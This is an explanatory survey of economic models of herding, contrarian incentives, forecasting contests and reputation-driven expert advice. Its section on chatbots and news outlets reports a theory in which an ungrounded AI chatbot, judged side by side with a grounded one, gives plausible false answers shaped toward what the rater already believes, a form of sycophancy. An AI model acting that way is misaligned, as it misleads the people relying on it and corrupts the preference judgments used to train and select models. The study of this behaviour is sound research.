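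A taste for dissent can lead to more copying, as *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) shows. Suppose a rise and a fall are equally likely at first. One analyst in five has strong evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the rest have weak evidence, which is right 70% of the time. The first analyst says "rise". Without a taste for dissent, a second analyst with weak evidence of a fall still thinks a rise is 52% likely and also says "rise". Only strong evidence of a fall would make the second analyst dissent, so a second "rise" adds little information, and the two forecasts together put the probability of a rise at 75%. A third analyst with strong evidence of a fall then says "fall".

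Now suppose the second analyst likes to differ, and will agree only if a rise is at least 55% likely. Even weak bad news would then lead to dissent, so a second "rise" forecast must come from an analyst with good news. Agreement is strong evidence when it comes from someone who dislikes agreeing, and two "rise" forecasts in a row put the probability of a rise at 87%. Strong bad news would lower it only to 62%, still above the 55% threshold, so the third analyst agrees despite having the same taste for dissent, and so does everyone after that. Heinsalu notes that other researchers had found such preferences to reduce herding and, if moderate, to improve learning in the long run. His own result concerns how often each person matches those who went before.

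In that example the analysts receive their evidence for free. Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026), in *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, ask whether rewarding unpopular actions makes people pay for new evidence. Each person sees all earlier choices, decides how much research to buy, and then chooses between two actions. The right action earns 1. Whichever action the person chooses, they lose *k* times its popularity, which in the simplest case is the share of predecessors who chose it.

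Research is worth doing only if it could change the decision, so it is most valuable to someone who would otherwise be indifferent between the two actions. Once a consensus forms, people stop doing research and copy each other. But as they copy, the popular action becomes more crowded and the other more attractive, until someone is close enough to indifferent that research is worth doing again.

The premium has to be large enough for this to work at every level of confidence. Popularity can move the point of indifference anywhere between (1 − *k*)/2 and (1 + *k*)/2. If *k* is 0.5, the range is 25% to 75%, so no amount of crowding will make people indifferent when they are 90% sure of something. If *k* is at least 1, indifference is possible at any belief. Weak evidence must also cost little. To an indifferent person, evidence with a hundredth of the precision is worth about a tenth as much,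 so it has to cost less than a tenth as much. Ivanik and Lukyanov prove, for normally distributed signals whose cost is a power of their precision, that public belief is certain to converge on the truth from any starting point only if both conditions hold. They assume that any fixed cost disappears in the long run and that popularity changes ever more slowly as the record grows.

If popularity depends mostly on the latest choice, the premium can stop research altogether. In one example, *k* is 1 and each new choice gets 80% of the weight. The first person buys a signal that is right about 52% of the time. Public belief moves from 50% to 52%, but the popularity of the chosen action jumps to 90%, so the next person takes the other action without doing any research. The choices then alternate forever and are right half the time. If popularity were the average of all past choices, people in the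 same situation would eventually learn the truth.

A fixed fee for each piece of research also ends learning sooner or later. Ivanik and Lukyanov work out a case in which every signal is right two times in three and costs 0.05:

| Premium *k* | Chance that the final public belief points the wrong way | Average number of signals bought | Long-run share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 | 67% |
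| 0.3 | 20% | 3.6 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 7 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 10.6 | 94% |
| 2 | 6% | 10.6 | 69% |

Up to about 0.88, a larger premium leads to more research, and both beliefs and choices improve. Above that level, research stops increasing, and some people deliberately choose the action they believe is wrong because fewer others choose it. With a premium of 2, an investor who knew about the premium and studied the whole record would be right 94% of the time, while the analysts' recommendations would be right only 69% of the time.

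## Rewards that depend on how other experts do

A premium for unpopular actions rewards dissent directly, and competition among experts might do so indirectly. When a bank promotes one of its analysts, or a newspaper profiles the year's best forecaster, an expert who repeats what the others say can hardly come out ahead of them. Whether this competition produces contrarians depends on how each expert's reward varies with the others' performance.

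### When rivalry changes nothing

Ottaviani and Sørensen consider several experts who report at the same time. Each expert's reward rises with their own ability and may fall as the other experts' ability rises. According to their Proposition 8, each expert still behaves like a lone expert who cares only about their own reputation.

Suppose Alice and Bob both forecast the share price in the stock example, and each has an even chance of being able. For Bob, being able is worth 1 if Alice is not able and only 0.4 if she is. If *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are their reputations once the outcome is known, his payoff is

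*r*ᴮ(1 − *r*ᴬ) + 0.4 *r*ᴮ*r*ᴬ = *r*ᴮ(1 − 0.6 *r*ᴬ)

If Alice is honest, her reputation will be 0.643 with probability 0.7 and 0.167 with probability 0.3. These probabilities are the same whether the shares rise or fall, and Bob's message does not affect them. He can therefore replace *r*ᴬ with its average, 0.5, which makes his expected payoff 0.7 times his expected reputation. Multiplying by 0.7 does not change which message is best for him, so he can report honestly at the same priors as before, from 30% to 70%.

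The general proof takes the same steps. Let *u*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) be the reward of an expert with ability *t*ᵢ whose rivals have abilities *t*₋ᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the rivals' expected reputations equal their starting reputations in every state, so the expert acts as if the reward were

*v*(*t*ᵢ) = E[*u*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ)]

where the average is over the rivals' abilities. This is an ordinary concern for one's own reputation, and the result holds whether or not experts know how able they are.

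Competition among advisers can reveal more information when they are partisan than when they care about their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite earlier proofs that a decision maker who consults several perfectly informed partisans at once can learn everything they know. Adding reputation-minded experts gives the evaluator more reports, but each report is as vague as it would be if that expert were the only one.

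The proposition requires the experts' abilities to be independent of each other and of the state, and their signals to be independent given the state and their abilities. Otherwise Alice's success or failure would affect how the evaluator judges Bob. The evaluator must also learn the state, because without it the evaluator would have to check each expert's report against the other's.

Rewards must also follow expected utility, meaning that a reputation is worth the average value of the abilities the expert might have. An even chance of a reputation of 0.4 or 0.6 is therefore worth as much as a certain 0.5. This condition fails if an employer hires only the expert with the highest reputation. If a rival's reputation is 0.55, an expert who stays at 0.5 gets nothing, but one who takes an even chance of 0.4 or 0.6 is hired half the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen say that their proposition does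 not cover this case.

If Bob hears Alice's forecast before he speaks, her reputation is no longer an average to him, because he knows which movement in the shares would raise it and which would lower it. Suppose the prior is 60%, Alice has said "rise" and Bob has equally strong bad news. He copied her when he cared only about his own reputation. If ability is instead worth something to him only when Alice lacks it, copying gives him an expected payoff of 0.193 and dissent gives 0.250, because dissent benefits him exactly when Alice turns out to be wrong. With good news he would still agree with her, so rivalry makes him honest after either signal. It has this effect whenever being the only able expert is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as being one of two.

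### Being the only able expert

In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) study an expert who speaks after another and is most valuable if he alone is able. They find that he always opposes the first expert's report if being the only able expert is valuable enough, and that otherwise he may herd.

Scharfstein and Stein's example, in which two able managers always see the same evidence, can illustrate both outcomes. Alice has declined to invest, Bob has good news, and he considers the two states equally likely. If the market expects him to act on his own evidence, it will draw these conclusions:

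| Bob's decision | Chance that only Bob is able | Chance that both are able |
|---|---|---|
| Right, same as Alice's | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Right, different from Alice's | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong, same as Alice's | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Wrong, different from Alice's | 0.07 | 0 |

Two able managers never disagree, so disagreement shows that they aren't both able. This discouraged Bob from dissenting when he wanted only to look able. But he loses less by dissenting if he would gain little from looking like one of two able managers. Dissent gives him a 0.33 chance of looking like the only able manager, while copying gives him a 0.17 chance of that and a 0.33 chance that both look able. He therefore follows his own evidence if looking like the only able manager is worth at least about twice as much to him as looking like one of two.

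So far Bob is only reporting his evidence honestly. He would oppose Alice whatever his evidence only if he also gained from dissenting when his evidence agrees with hers. In that case his evidence is 82% likely to be right, and dissent would give him only a 0.16 chance of looking like the only able manager, against 0.20 from agreeing. No premium for being the only able manager would then make him oppose her. If able managers were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, dissent would raise that chance to 0.24, while agreement would still give him 0.20. Agreement would also give a 0.40 chance that both look able, so he would oppose her if being the only able manager were worth more than about 11 times as much as being one of two. Once the market expects this, his opposition reveals as little about his evidence as copying did in Scharfstein and Stein's equilibrium.

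In the models of Avery and Chevalier and of Levy, experts contradict others because they know something about their own ability. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, note that in Effinger and Polborn's model experts contradict others without knowing their own ability. Rivalry is thus a separate source of contrarian advice, although experts ignore the evidence entirely only when the extra reward for outdoing rivals is rather large.

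### A stronger expert who blurs the comparison

The published version of Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2025) drops a different assumption, that the evaluator always learns the truth. Two experts simultaneously report which of two equally likely states is true. A "wise" expert has perfect evidence, while a "normal" one has evidence that is right with probability γ, between one half and one. Experts know their own type, but others know only that the stronger expert is more likely to be wise than the weaker one. After the reports, the evaluator learns the state with probability μ, called the probability of feedback.

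Wise experts care only about their own reputation, and they report honestly. Normal experts compare themselves with their rival. In the main version of the model, a normal expert's payoff is their share of the two reputations:

own reputation / (own reputation + rival's reputation)

Suppose a senior analyst has a 90% chance of being wise, a junior analyst has a 50% chance, and normal analysts are right 70% of the time. If the evaluator expects honesty and never learns the truth, the results are:

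| | Senior's reputation | Junior's reputation | Senior's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| They disagree | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Disagreement hurts both reputations, but the evaluator mostly blames the junior, so a normal senior wants to disagree. The senior can't see the junior's report in advance, but it will match the senior's own evidence 64% of the time. By reporting the opposite of that evidence, the senior raises the chance of disagreement from 36% to 64% and the expected share from 0.72 to 0.80.

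If the evaluator learns the truth, the senior expects a share of 0.47 from honesty and 0.20 from lying, because only normal experts are ever wrong and one error therefore reduces an expert's reputation to zero. With these numbers, the senior is honest if the evaluator learns the truth more than 23% of the time, sometimes lies between 15% and 23%, and always lies below 15%.

Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez prove in their Proposition 4 that the equilibrium always has this form and that the weaker expert is always honest. The region where the stronger expert always lies exists only if that expert's reputation is high enough, and a higher reputation raises both thresholds. More accurate evidence for normal experts raises the upper threshold, since it helps the stronger expert predict what the weaker one will say.

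Two experts with equal reputations gain nothing from this trick. If the truth stays hidden, each has a share of one half whether they agree or not, so even a small chance of feedback keeps them honest (Proposition 3). Experts who do not compare themselves with each other are also honest, however unequal their reputations are (Proposition 2).

Theorem 1 extends the result to other payoffs under two conditions. An expert who is ahead must gain at least as much from lowering the rival's reputation as from raising their own by the same amount, and an expert who is behind must gain at least as much from raising their own as from lowering the rival's. The stronger expert then always lies if their reputation is high enough and feedback is rare enough. The difference between the two reputations is a payoff that meets these conditions. It is also an expected-utility reward of the kind that Proposition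 8 allows, so in this case the expert lies only because the truth is hidden from the evaluator. An evaluator who can't check the reports against the outcome checks them against each other, so one expert's report can damage the other's reputation.

Lying may have little effect on how often experts disagree. In the example, the two analysts disagree in 17% of cases when everyone is honest and in 20% when normal seniors always lie. The difference is small because nine in ten seniors are wise. But Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that a wise senior may contradict evidence that the senior knows to be conclusive, if wise experts also care enough about the comparison and feedback is rare enough. If wise experts are sometimes wrong, an error no longer proves that an expert is normal, and experts may lie even when feedback is more frequent.

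Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez suggest the Count of Floridablanca as a historical parallel. As minister to Charles III of Spain, he dismissed the Count of Aranda's warnings that Spain needed to reorganize the government of its American colonies. They admit it is hard to attribute real disputes to such a motive. To fit the model, Floridablanca would need to have had evidence that Aranda was right, and the historical record would look the same if he had simply disagreed.

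### A prize for the closest forecast

Many forecasting surveys reward whoever comes closest to the outcome. A forecaster who wants to win has to be nearly right, but also needs few rivals with similar forecasts, and so has a reason to move away from the consensus.

Suppose there are very many forecasters and all beliefs are normally distributed. Let *v* be the precision of the prior (one divided by its variance) and *s* the precision of each forecaster's private evidence. Let *y* be the value a forecaster's evidence points to and *m* the forecast they publish, both measured as distances from the consensus. The honest forecast is *wy*, where *w* = *s*/(*v* + *s*). If every rival publishes *C* times their own *y*, what value of *C* would make a forecaster want to do the same?

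With so many rivals, a forecast of *m* can win only if the outcome is almost exactly *m*. The chance of winning is then proportional to

(likelihood that the outcome is *m*) / (density of rival forecasts at *m* when the outcome is *m*)

Apart from constants, the logarithm of the top line is −(*v* + *s*)(*m* − *wy*)²/2. For the bottom line, a rival who publishes *m* must have evidence pointing to *m*/*C*, which misses the outcome by *m*/*C* − *m*. The logarithm of that density is −*s*(*m*/*C* − *m*)²/2. Subtracting the second from the first and setting the slope with respect to *m* to zero gives

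(*v* + *s*)(*m* − *wy*) = *sm*(1 − *C*)²/*C*²

In equilibrium the forecaster behaves like everyone else, so *m* = *Cy*. Substituting this and collecting terms leaves

*vC*² + *sC* − *s* = 0

*C* = [√(*s*² + 4*vs*) − *s*] / (2*v*)

This is the equilibrium weight that Ottaviani and Sørensen derive in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. It always lies between the honest weight *w* and 1, so forecasters exaggerate what their private evidence tells them. For a consensus of 2% and evidence pointing to 4%, the forecasts are:

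| Precision of evidence compared with the prior | Honest weight | Contest weight | Honest forecast | Contest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.25 | 0.43 | 2.50% | 2.87% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.618 | 3.00% | 3.24% |
| Three times | 0.75 | 0.79 | 3.50% | 3.58% |

With equal precision, the contest pushes the forecast up to 3.24%, while wanting to look well informed to a trusting audience pulls it down to 2.5%. Forecasters with weak evidence exaggerate most. If they were all honest, their forecasts would bunch around the consensus, so a forecaster who moved away from it would have fewer rivals with similar forecasts.

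Exaggeration makes each forecaster less accurate, raising the average squared error by about 6% in the equal-precision case. But it can make the average of all the forecasts more accurate. Honest forecasters all give weight to the same 2% consensus, so averaging their forecasts cancels their private errors but leaves the average too close to 2%. If growth turns out to be 4%, the average forecast in a large group is 3% if the forecasters are honest and 3.24% if they are contestants. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, prove that competition improves the crowd's forecast in this way. An investor who reads only the survey average may therefore be better off when the forecasters compete for a prize.

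Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez report that in the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, forecasters also differentiate themselves more as their number grows. With only a few rivals, a forecaster can win without being almost exactly right, so there is less need to choose a forecast that few others would make. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that forecasters randomize when their private evidence is highly correlated, since those with the same evidence would otherwise publish the same number and have to share the prize.

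### Forecasters who all know the same thing

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, study the extreme case, in which forecasters have no private evidence. They all know the true probability of each outcome and roughly what the others will predict, because they talk to each other and read the same press. Heavy users of forecasts track each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time.

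In Laster and colleagues' model, a forecaster's pay falls with the squared error of the forecast and rises with the publicity it brings. The forecasters who correctly predict the outcome share publicity worth *P*. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who predict it, each of them can expect publicity worth *Pf*(*x*)/*n*(*x*).

Suppose growth will be 2% with probability 0.4, 1% or 3% with probability 0.2 each, and 0% or 4% with probability 0.1 each. There are 100 forecasters. If only accuracy counts, they all say 2%. If only publicity counts, they spread out. If they all said 2%, each would expect 0.004*P*, while anyone who switched to 4% would be the only one making that forecast and would expect 0.1*P*. Forecasters keep switching until every forecast has the same expected reward, which happens when *n*(*x*) = 100*f*(*x*). Forty of them then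 say 2%, twenty each say 1% and 3%, and ten each say 0% and 4%.

When both motives matter, the equilibrium is

*n*(*x*) = *Pf*(*x*) / (*k* + *rd*²)

Here *d* is the distance of *x* from the mean, *r* is the weight on accuracy relative to publicity, and *k* is set so that the numbers add up to the total number of forecasters. If a forecaster loses as much by missing the mean by one point as a forecaster at the mean can expect to gain from publicity, about 62 forecasters predict 2%, 16 predict 1%, 16 predict 3%, 3 predict 0% and 3 predict 4%.

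These forecasters all hold the same beliefs, so a wide range of published forecasts need not mean that experts disagree, and a bold forecast need not mean that its author has unusual evidence. In this model, a forecast of 4% shows only that few enough others chose that number to make it worth choosing, whereas in the contest with private evidence it shows that the forecaster has seen strong signs of growth.

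Laster and colleagues also show that the average forecast is unbiased if the probabilities are symmetric, because forecasters who find one side crowded move to the other. When employers differ in how much they pay for publicity, the forecasters paid most for it make the forecasts farthest from the mean. Laster and colleagues test this prediction with survey data.

The model assumes that forecasters are rewarded for being the best but punished little for being the worst. Laster and colleagues observe that the press celebrates the best forecaster but has little reason to embarrass the worst, since firms supply their forecasts for free and might stop. If newspapers also named the year's worst forecaster, extreme forecasts would be less attractive.

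### Fixed prizes and inferred reputations

Forecasters in a contest can keep exaggerating because the organizer fixes the rule in advance. Whoever publishes the number closest to the outcome wins, even if everyone knows that the numbers are exaggerated. An evaluator who is trying to judge ability corrects for the exaggeration first, and may well prefer someone other than the winner.

If growth turns out to be 3% in the contest with equal precision, a forecaster who published exactly 3.0% wins and one who published 2.7% loses. Anyone who knows the equilibrium can divide each forecast's distance from the consensus by 0.618 to find how far the forecaster's evidence was from the consensus. The winner's evidence pointed to about 3.6% and the loser's to about 3.1%. The loser's evidence was closer to the truth, so a rational evaluator would think better of the loser.

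If forecasters cared about that evaluator's opinion instead of the prize, the rule *m* = *Cy* would no longer hold, and their forecasts would be vague rather than slanted.

Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez use the same distinction to separate their result from the contest models. In a contest, even identical forecasters want to make different forecasts, since each gains from sharing the prize with fewer people. In their own model, identical experts are honest, and only the stronger of two unequal experts gains from disagreeing. That expert's gain also depends on how far ahead they are in reputation. If a prize went to whoever had the higher reputation, a sufficiently strong expert would win it whether they agreed or disagreed, as long as the truth stayed hidden, and would have no reason to lie.

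Prizes distort probability forecasts too. Suppose two forecasters both believe that the shares have a 60% chance of rising, and the one with the smaller squared error wins. If both report 60%, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one reports 61% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the shares rise, and so has a 60% chance. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their true beliefs. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that unless winner-take-all competitions are carefully designed, they can encourage forecasters to take big risks.

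A lottery can remove the distortion while still awarding a single prize. Suppose the organizer gives the first forecaster a chance of winning equal to

½ + (rival's squared error − own squared error)/2

The rival's error is now a separate term that the forecaster can't influence, much as Alice's reputation was for Bob. The forecaster therefore does best by minimizing their own expected squared error, which means reporting 60%. But after a single event, an honest forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a rise at 60% wins the draw against a rival who says 90% only 54.5% of the time, so an organizer needs many events to find the best forecaster this way.

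## An audience that must choose one adviser

A client who must follow one of two advisers usually has only their conflicting answers and a rough idea of the facts, without the rule that a contest organizer fixes in advance. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Johannes Hörner and Paula Onuchic, examines what the advisers will say to such a client and which one the client should pick. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result on rivalry does not cover this winner-take-all case.

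### Checking two reports against rough evidence

Suppose an investor must choose between two analysts who forecast next year's growth, which is equally likely to be any figure from 1% to 3%. One analyst knows the exact figure, and the other, whom Hörner and Onuchic call the quack, knows nothing about it. Both analysts know who is informed, but the investor thinks each is equally likely to be. The analysts publish their forecasts at the same time, and each wants only to be chosen. The investor must choose before learning the true figure, but has a private estimate that is off by at most half a percentage point, with every error in that range equally likely.

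If the informed analyst is honest, that analyst's figure always lies within half a point of the investor's evidence, so any figure farther away must come from the quack. The quack's figure passes this check only by luck. If growth will be 2.4%, for example, the investor's evidence points somewhere between 1.9% and 2.9%:

| Quack's figure | Evidence that exposes the quack | Chance that both figures pass |
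|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Above 2.7% | 0.8 |
| 2.0% | Above 2.5% | 0.6 |
| 1.6% | Above 2.1% | 0.2 |
| 1.2% | Any | 0 |

The investor can always tell which analyst is informed if their figures are more than a point apart. When both figures are consistent with the evidence, it doesn't matter which is closer to it. Evidence pointing to 2.3% fits a true figure of 2.0% just as well as one of 2.4%, because small errors are no more likely than larger ones.

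Theorem 1 describes the equilibrium that gives the investor the best chance of picking the informed analyst. The informed analyst tells the truth. The quack picks a figure at random from the same distribution as the truth, so in this example every figure from 1% to 3% is equally likely. If only one figure passes the check, the investor picks the analyst who gave it. If both pass, the investor is more likely to pick the analyst whose figure is farther from 2%.

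Both figures pass 5/12 of the time, and the investor then picks the uninformed analyst half the time. Overall, the investor picks the informed analyst 19/24 of the time, or about 79%.

### Why the investor favours the bolder figure

Since the quack's figures have the same distribution as the truth, two figures that both pass, such as 2.1% and 2.6%, are equally likely to be the true one. The investor therefore loses nothing by favouring either, but the choice affects what the quack will say.

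Suppose the investor tossed a coin whenever both figures passed. A guess of 2% passes half the time, so it would win a quarter of the time. A guess of 3% passes only when the investor's evidence points above 2.5%. This happens a quarter of the time, so the guess would win an eighth of the time. The quack would therefore always say 2%, the familiar pull towards the consensus. Always saying 2% can't be an equilibrium either, because an investor who expected it would reject anyone who said 2%.

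The quack is willing to use the whole range only if every figure is equally likely to win:

(chance that the figure passes) × (chance that the investor picks it if it passes) = 5/24

| Quack's figure | Chance that it passes | Chance that the investor picks it if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1.5% or 2.5% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1% or 3% | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Many tie-breaking rules produce these odds. In one, the investor looks only at how far the bolder figure is from 2%, and picks that figure 63% of the time if it is half a point away and 83% of the time if it is a full point away.

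Under this rule, an informed analyst who knows that growth will be 2.6% does better to say so than to exaggerate. An honest analyst wins 80% of the time. Saying 2.8% instead would raise the chance of winning a tie from 51% to 63%, but the figure would fail the check one time in five. If the investor tosses a coin when neither figure passes, the exaggerator wins only 74% of the time. Even if the investor always picks the exaggerator in that case, the chance is slightly below 79%.

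The reward for boldness is just large enough to compensate someone who is guessing. The informed analyst has more to lose than the quack by moving to a bolder figure, because the truth always passes the check and the quack's bold guesses often fail it. Hörner and Onuchic prove that whenever the tie-breaking rule makes the quack indifferent between all figures, honesty is the informed analyst's only best response.

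### Payment by choice and payment by belief

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert's reward is the evaluator's belief about the expert's ability, so two experts who seem equally able must receive the same reward. But an investor who thinks two analysts are equally likely to be informed still has to pick one, and can base the choice on what they said.

Suppose each analyst were instead paid in proportion to the investor's belief that he was the informed one. If the investor expected the quack to choose each figure as often as it turns out to be true, both analysts would receive half the full reward whenever both figures passed. The quack would then have the same incentives as under a coin toss and would move to 2%.

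Hörner and Onuchic think that basing an expert's reward on what the audience believes about them suits people who value esteem for its own sake. Basing it on whom the audience chooses fits better when a reputation matters because somebody will later hire, promote or follow one adviser over another. They conclude that whether an honest equilibrium exists may depend on which situation the expert is in.

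The comparison is inexact because the informed analyst here has perfect evidence and knows it, unlike most of Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts. Also, the temptation in their Proposition 1 affects experts who have evidence to report, whereas under the coin toss the quack, who has none, is pulled towards the middle.

Hörner and Onuchic also study two advisers with imperfect evidence, one of whom sees only a blurred version of what the other sees. The better-informed adviser still reports honestly in the investor's best equilibrium.

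### When the quack plays safe

In the growth example, the quack makes forecasts across the whole range because every growth figure is equally likely and the two analysts start with equal reputations. If either condition fails, the quack can become more cautious, but the informed analyst remains honest.

Suppose first that growth figures near 2% are more likely than extreme ones. The quack then copies the distribution of the true figures up to some distance from 2% and never announces a figure farther away, because such figures fail the check too often for any advantage in ties to make up for it. If the probability density falls in a straight line from its peak at 2% to zero at 1% and 3%, the quack stays between about 1.2% and 2.8%. An analyst who announces a figure outside that range must be the informed one.

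In the next case, growth figures are again equally likely, but the investor gives Alice a 60% chance of being the informed analyst and Bob 40%. If Bob is the quack, he still uses the whole range, but if Alice is, she stays within two thirds of a point of 2%, between about 1.3% and 2.7%. The two thirds is the ratio of Bob's reputation to hers, 0.4/0.6. Because Alice would concentrate her guesses in the middle if she were the quack, moderate figures from her are more suspicious, by just enough to offset her better reputation. When both of their figures pass and hers is in that range, the investor is again undecided.

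A better reputation thus makes a quack more conventional. If the gap in reputation is large and the investor's evidence is good, the investor decides using the check alone. For example, if the evidence is accurate to within a quarter of a point, an investor who thinks Alice is more than two thirds likely to be informed picks her whenever her figure passes.

In the third variation, small errors in the investor's evidence are more likely than large ones, as with a bell curve. Evidence of 2.3% now favours 2.4% over 2.0%, and no evidence completely rules out a figure. The quack still uses the whole range but chooses moderate figures more often. If the evidence lies midway between two figures, the investor picks the bolder one, because the quack is less likely to have said it.

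Exact ties almost never occur in this version, so the investor's lean towards bold figures doesn't have to be an arbitrary choice between equals. This makes the result more convincing, because it would be odd if the informed analyst's honesty depended on how an indifferent investor chooses.

### Why a better procedure would not help

Hörner and Onuchic prove that an investor cannot improve the chance of picking the informed analyst by announcing a selection rule in advance or by organizing a debate. As long as the informed analyst is honest, the quack wins exactly when the investor makes a mistake, so the quack and the investor are playing a zero-sum game, in which announcing a strategy in advance brings no advantage.

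Whatever rule the investor announces, the quack can claim to be informed and report a figure drawn from the same distribution as the truth. Both advisers' figures then pass 5/12 of the time, and no rule can choose between them better than a coin toss in those cases, so the quack wins at least 5/24 of the time under any procedure. A similar argument shows that the investor cannot name the exact growth figure more than 79% of the time in any equilibrium.

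The investor does worse if the analysts speak in turn. A quack who goes second can stay close to the first analyst's figure, so the investor picks the first analyst whenever that analyst's figure passes. But then a quack who goes first wins whenever their guess of 2% passes. With evidence accurate to within a fifth of a point, the investor makes a mistake 10% of the time, compared with 9.3% when the analysts speak simultaneously.

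This limit applies only if the investor has to pick somebody. An investor who could credibly threaten to pick nobody could ask both analysts whether they are informed and reject both if both said yes. The quack would then gain nothing by lying, and the investor would always find the informed analyst.

### One analyst and an outside option

In another version, the investor can rely on a single analyst or turn instead to an established one whose chance of being informed is already known. Suppose the first analyst is equally likely to be informed or a quack.

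If the alternative adviser has a 50% chance of being informed, a quack guesses only between 1.5% and 2.5%. If that chance is 80%, the quack uses the whole range but favours the extremes, and is about 3.6 times as likely to say something close to 3% as something close to 2%. When evidence is accurate to within half a percentage point, the quack starts to favour the extremes once the alternative has a two-thirds chance of being informed.

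An investor with a poor alternative rejects the analyst only on strong evidence of ignorance, so the quack just needs to pass the check. An investor with a good alternative requires strong evidence of knowledge. A figure of 3% that passes is stronger evidence than a figure of 2% that passes, because a guess of 3% would pass only a quarter of the time and a guess of 2% would pass half the time.

With two analysts, bold figures have no such advantage. The investor checks both figures against the same evidence, so if that evidence is unusual, it is equally unusual for both.

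In the single-speaker version, concern for reputation produces both conformity and contradiction. An unproven adviser should agree with the consensus when the client has no good alternative, and risk contradicting it when competing with someone the client already trusts.

### Chatbots and news outlets

Hörner and Onuchic mainly apply their model to the side-by-side testing of AI chatbots. Developers show people two answers to the same question and use their choices to train the systems further or to decide which one to release. In the model, one chatbot is grounded, meaning it has access to the information needed to answer, and the other is not but can still produce a plausible answer. The person judging knows enough to rule out some answers.

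The model predicts that side-by-side testing rewards the grounded chatbot for answering truthfully, so all false answers come from the ungrounded one. In the simplest case, these false answers are as varied as true ones. When some answers are more likely to be correct than others, or when the ungrounded chatbot starts with the better reputation, its false answers become safer and closer to what the person already believes. Hörner and Onuchic regard this as a theory of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and suggest that researchers could test it by examining the pattern of chatbots' errors.

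They also cite earlier research in which people gave higher ratings to answers that matched their own beliefs. This casts some doubt on the prediction about the grounded chatbot, which stays honest in the model because people lean towards the less expected of two plausible answers.

The second application is to news outlets that compete for readers. Hörner and Onuchic show that gaps in knowledge between readers can widen even without the slant that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe, because readers who already know more are better at recognizing the informed outlet.

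Suppose one reader's evidence is accurate to within half a point, as the investor's was, and another's to within a quarter of a point. Neither knows the exact growth figure beforehand, but after hearing both sources, the first knows it 58% of the time and the second 77%. The variance of the first reader's estimate falls by 0.048 on average, to 0.015, while the second's falls by 0.016, to 0.002. By this measure the first reader gains more, because the second had less uncertainty to remove, but the second still ends up with much less uncertainty.

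Hörner and Onuchic connect this with an experiment by Angelucci and Prat, in which people tried to pick out the true news story from false ones. Whether a story suited a participant's politics mattered much less than their social and economic background. If background reflects how much people already know, the result fits the model, but background could affect people's judgments in other ways.

### What the honest equilibrium requires

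The model assumes that exactly one adviser is informed. If each adviser's knowledge were instead determined independently, both analysts might be informed and have the same figure. Either could then break the tie in their own favour by reporting a figure slightly above or below the truth, at little risk of failing the check. A rule that favours bold figures could therefore cause the exaggeration it avoids in the main model. Hörner and Onuchic leave open whether a gentler rule would prevent this.

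Both advisers also know who is informed. This follows if exactly one of them is informed and each knows whether they are, as in a dispute between a scientist and an impostor. The assumption fits less well when two honest forecasters each believe their own method is better.

Theorem 1 also describes only the best equilibrium for the investor. There are worse ones, and the model doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the best. In one of the worse equilibria, the analysts say only whether growth will be above or below 2%. The informed analyst answers truthfully, the quack guesses, and the investor picks the analyst whose answer matches the private evidence, or tosses a coin if both give the same answer. With evidence accurate to within half a point, the investor picks the informed analyst only 69% of the time, compared with 79% in the best equilibrium.

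Real audiences may also choose worse advisers than the investor does, even when the choice is easy. In a 2023 experiment, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues asked people to choose between an expert and a populist adviser. Participants chose the populist even when they knew exactly how both advisers worked, including in a case where a rational person could have identified the expert with certainty. Overconfidence explained only some of these choices. An audience that makes such mistakes may reward the quack more often than the model predicts, which would weaken the informed adviser's reason to be honest.

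## Who speaks first, who hears, and whether the truth comes out

An investor who must pick one of two analysts does worse if they speak in turn. An investor who just wants to hear everyone's evidence must also decide how the analysts will report. They can report separately, speak in front of each other, or confer in private, and outsiders can see the whole process or only the result. Each arrangement changes what the analysts believe when they speak, how much a mistake hurts them, or both.

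### How a first report silences the second

When Alice invested at a prior of 60%, the probability that the investment would pay rose to 78%. That was outside the truth-telling range, so Bob copied her whatever his evidence. The same can happen at that prior with two analysts who don't know their own ability and are each right 70% of the time. If the first honestly says "rise", the second says "rise" too, whatever the second's own evidence. If the first says "fall", the probability of a rise drops to 39% and the second reports honestly.

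The first analyst says "rise" 54% of the time, and in those cases the investor learns only one analyst's signal. If the analysts had reported separately, the investor would have learned both.

As in Alice and Bob's case, whether the loss matters depends on the payoffs. After one "rise", an investor who buys at any probability above 50% would still buy if the second analyst reported bad news, but one who needs 70% would not.

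With more speakers, even the first kind of investor is less accurate when they speak in turn than when they report separately. Suppose five such analysts speak in turn, starting from even odds, and tell the truth when indifferent. Once one outcome leads by two reports, every later analyst repeats it. If the first two have good news and the other three have bad news, the investor never learns that the majority had bad news. An investor who follows the reports is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% if all five report separately.

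### Who should speak first

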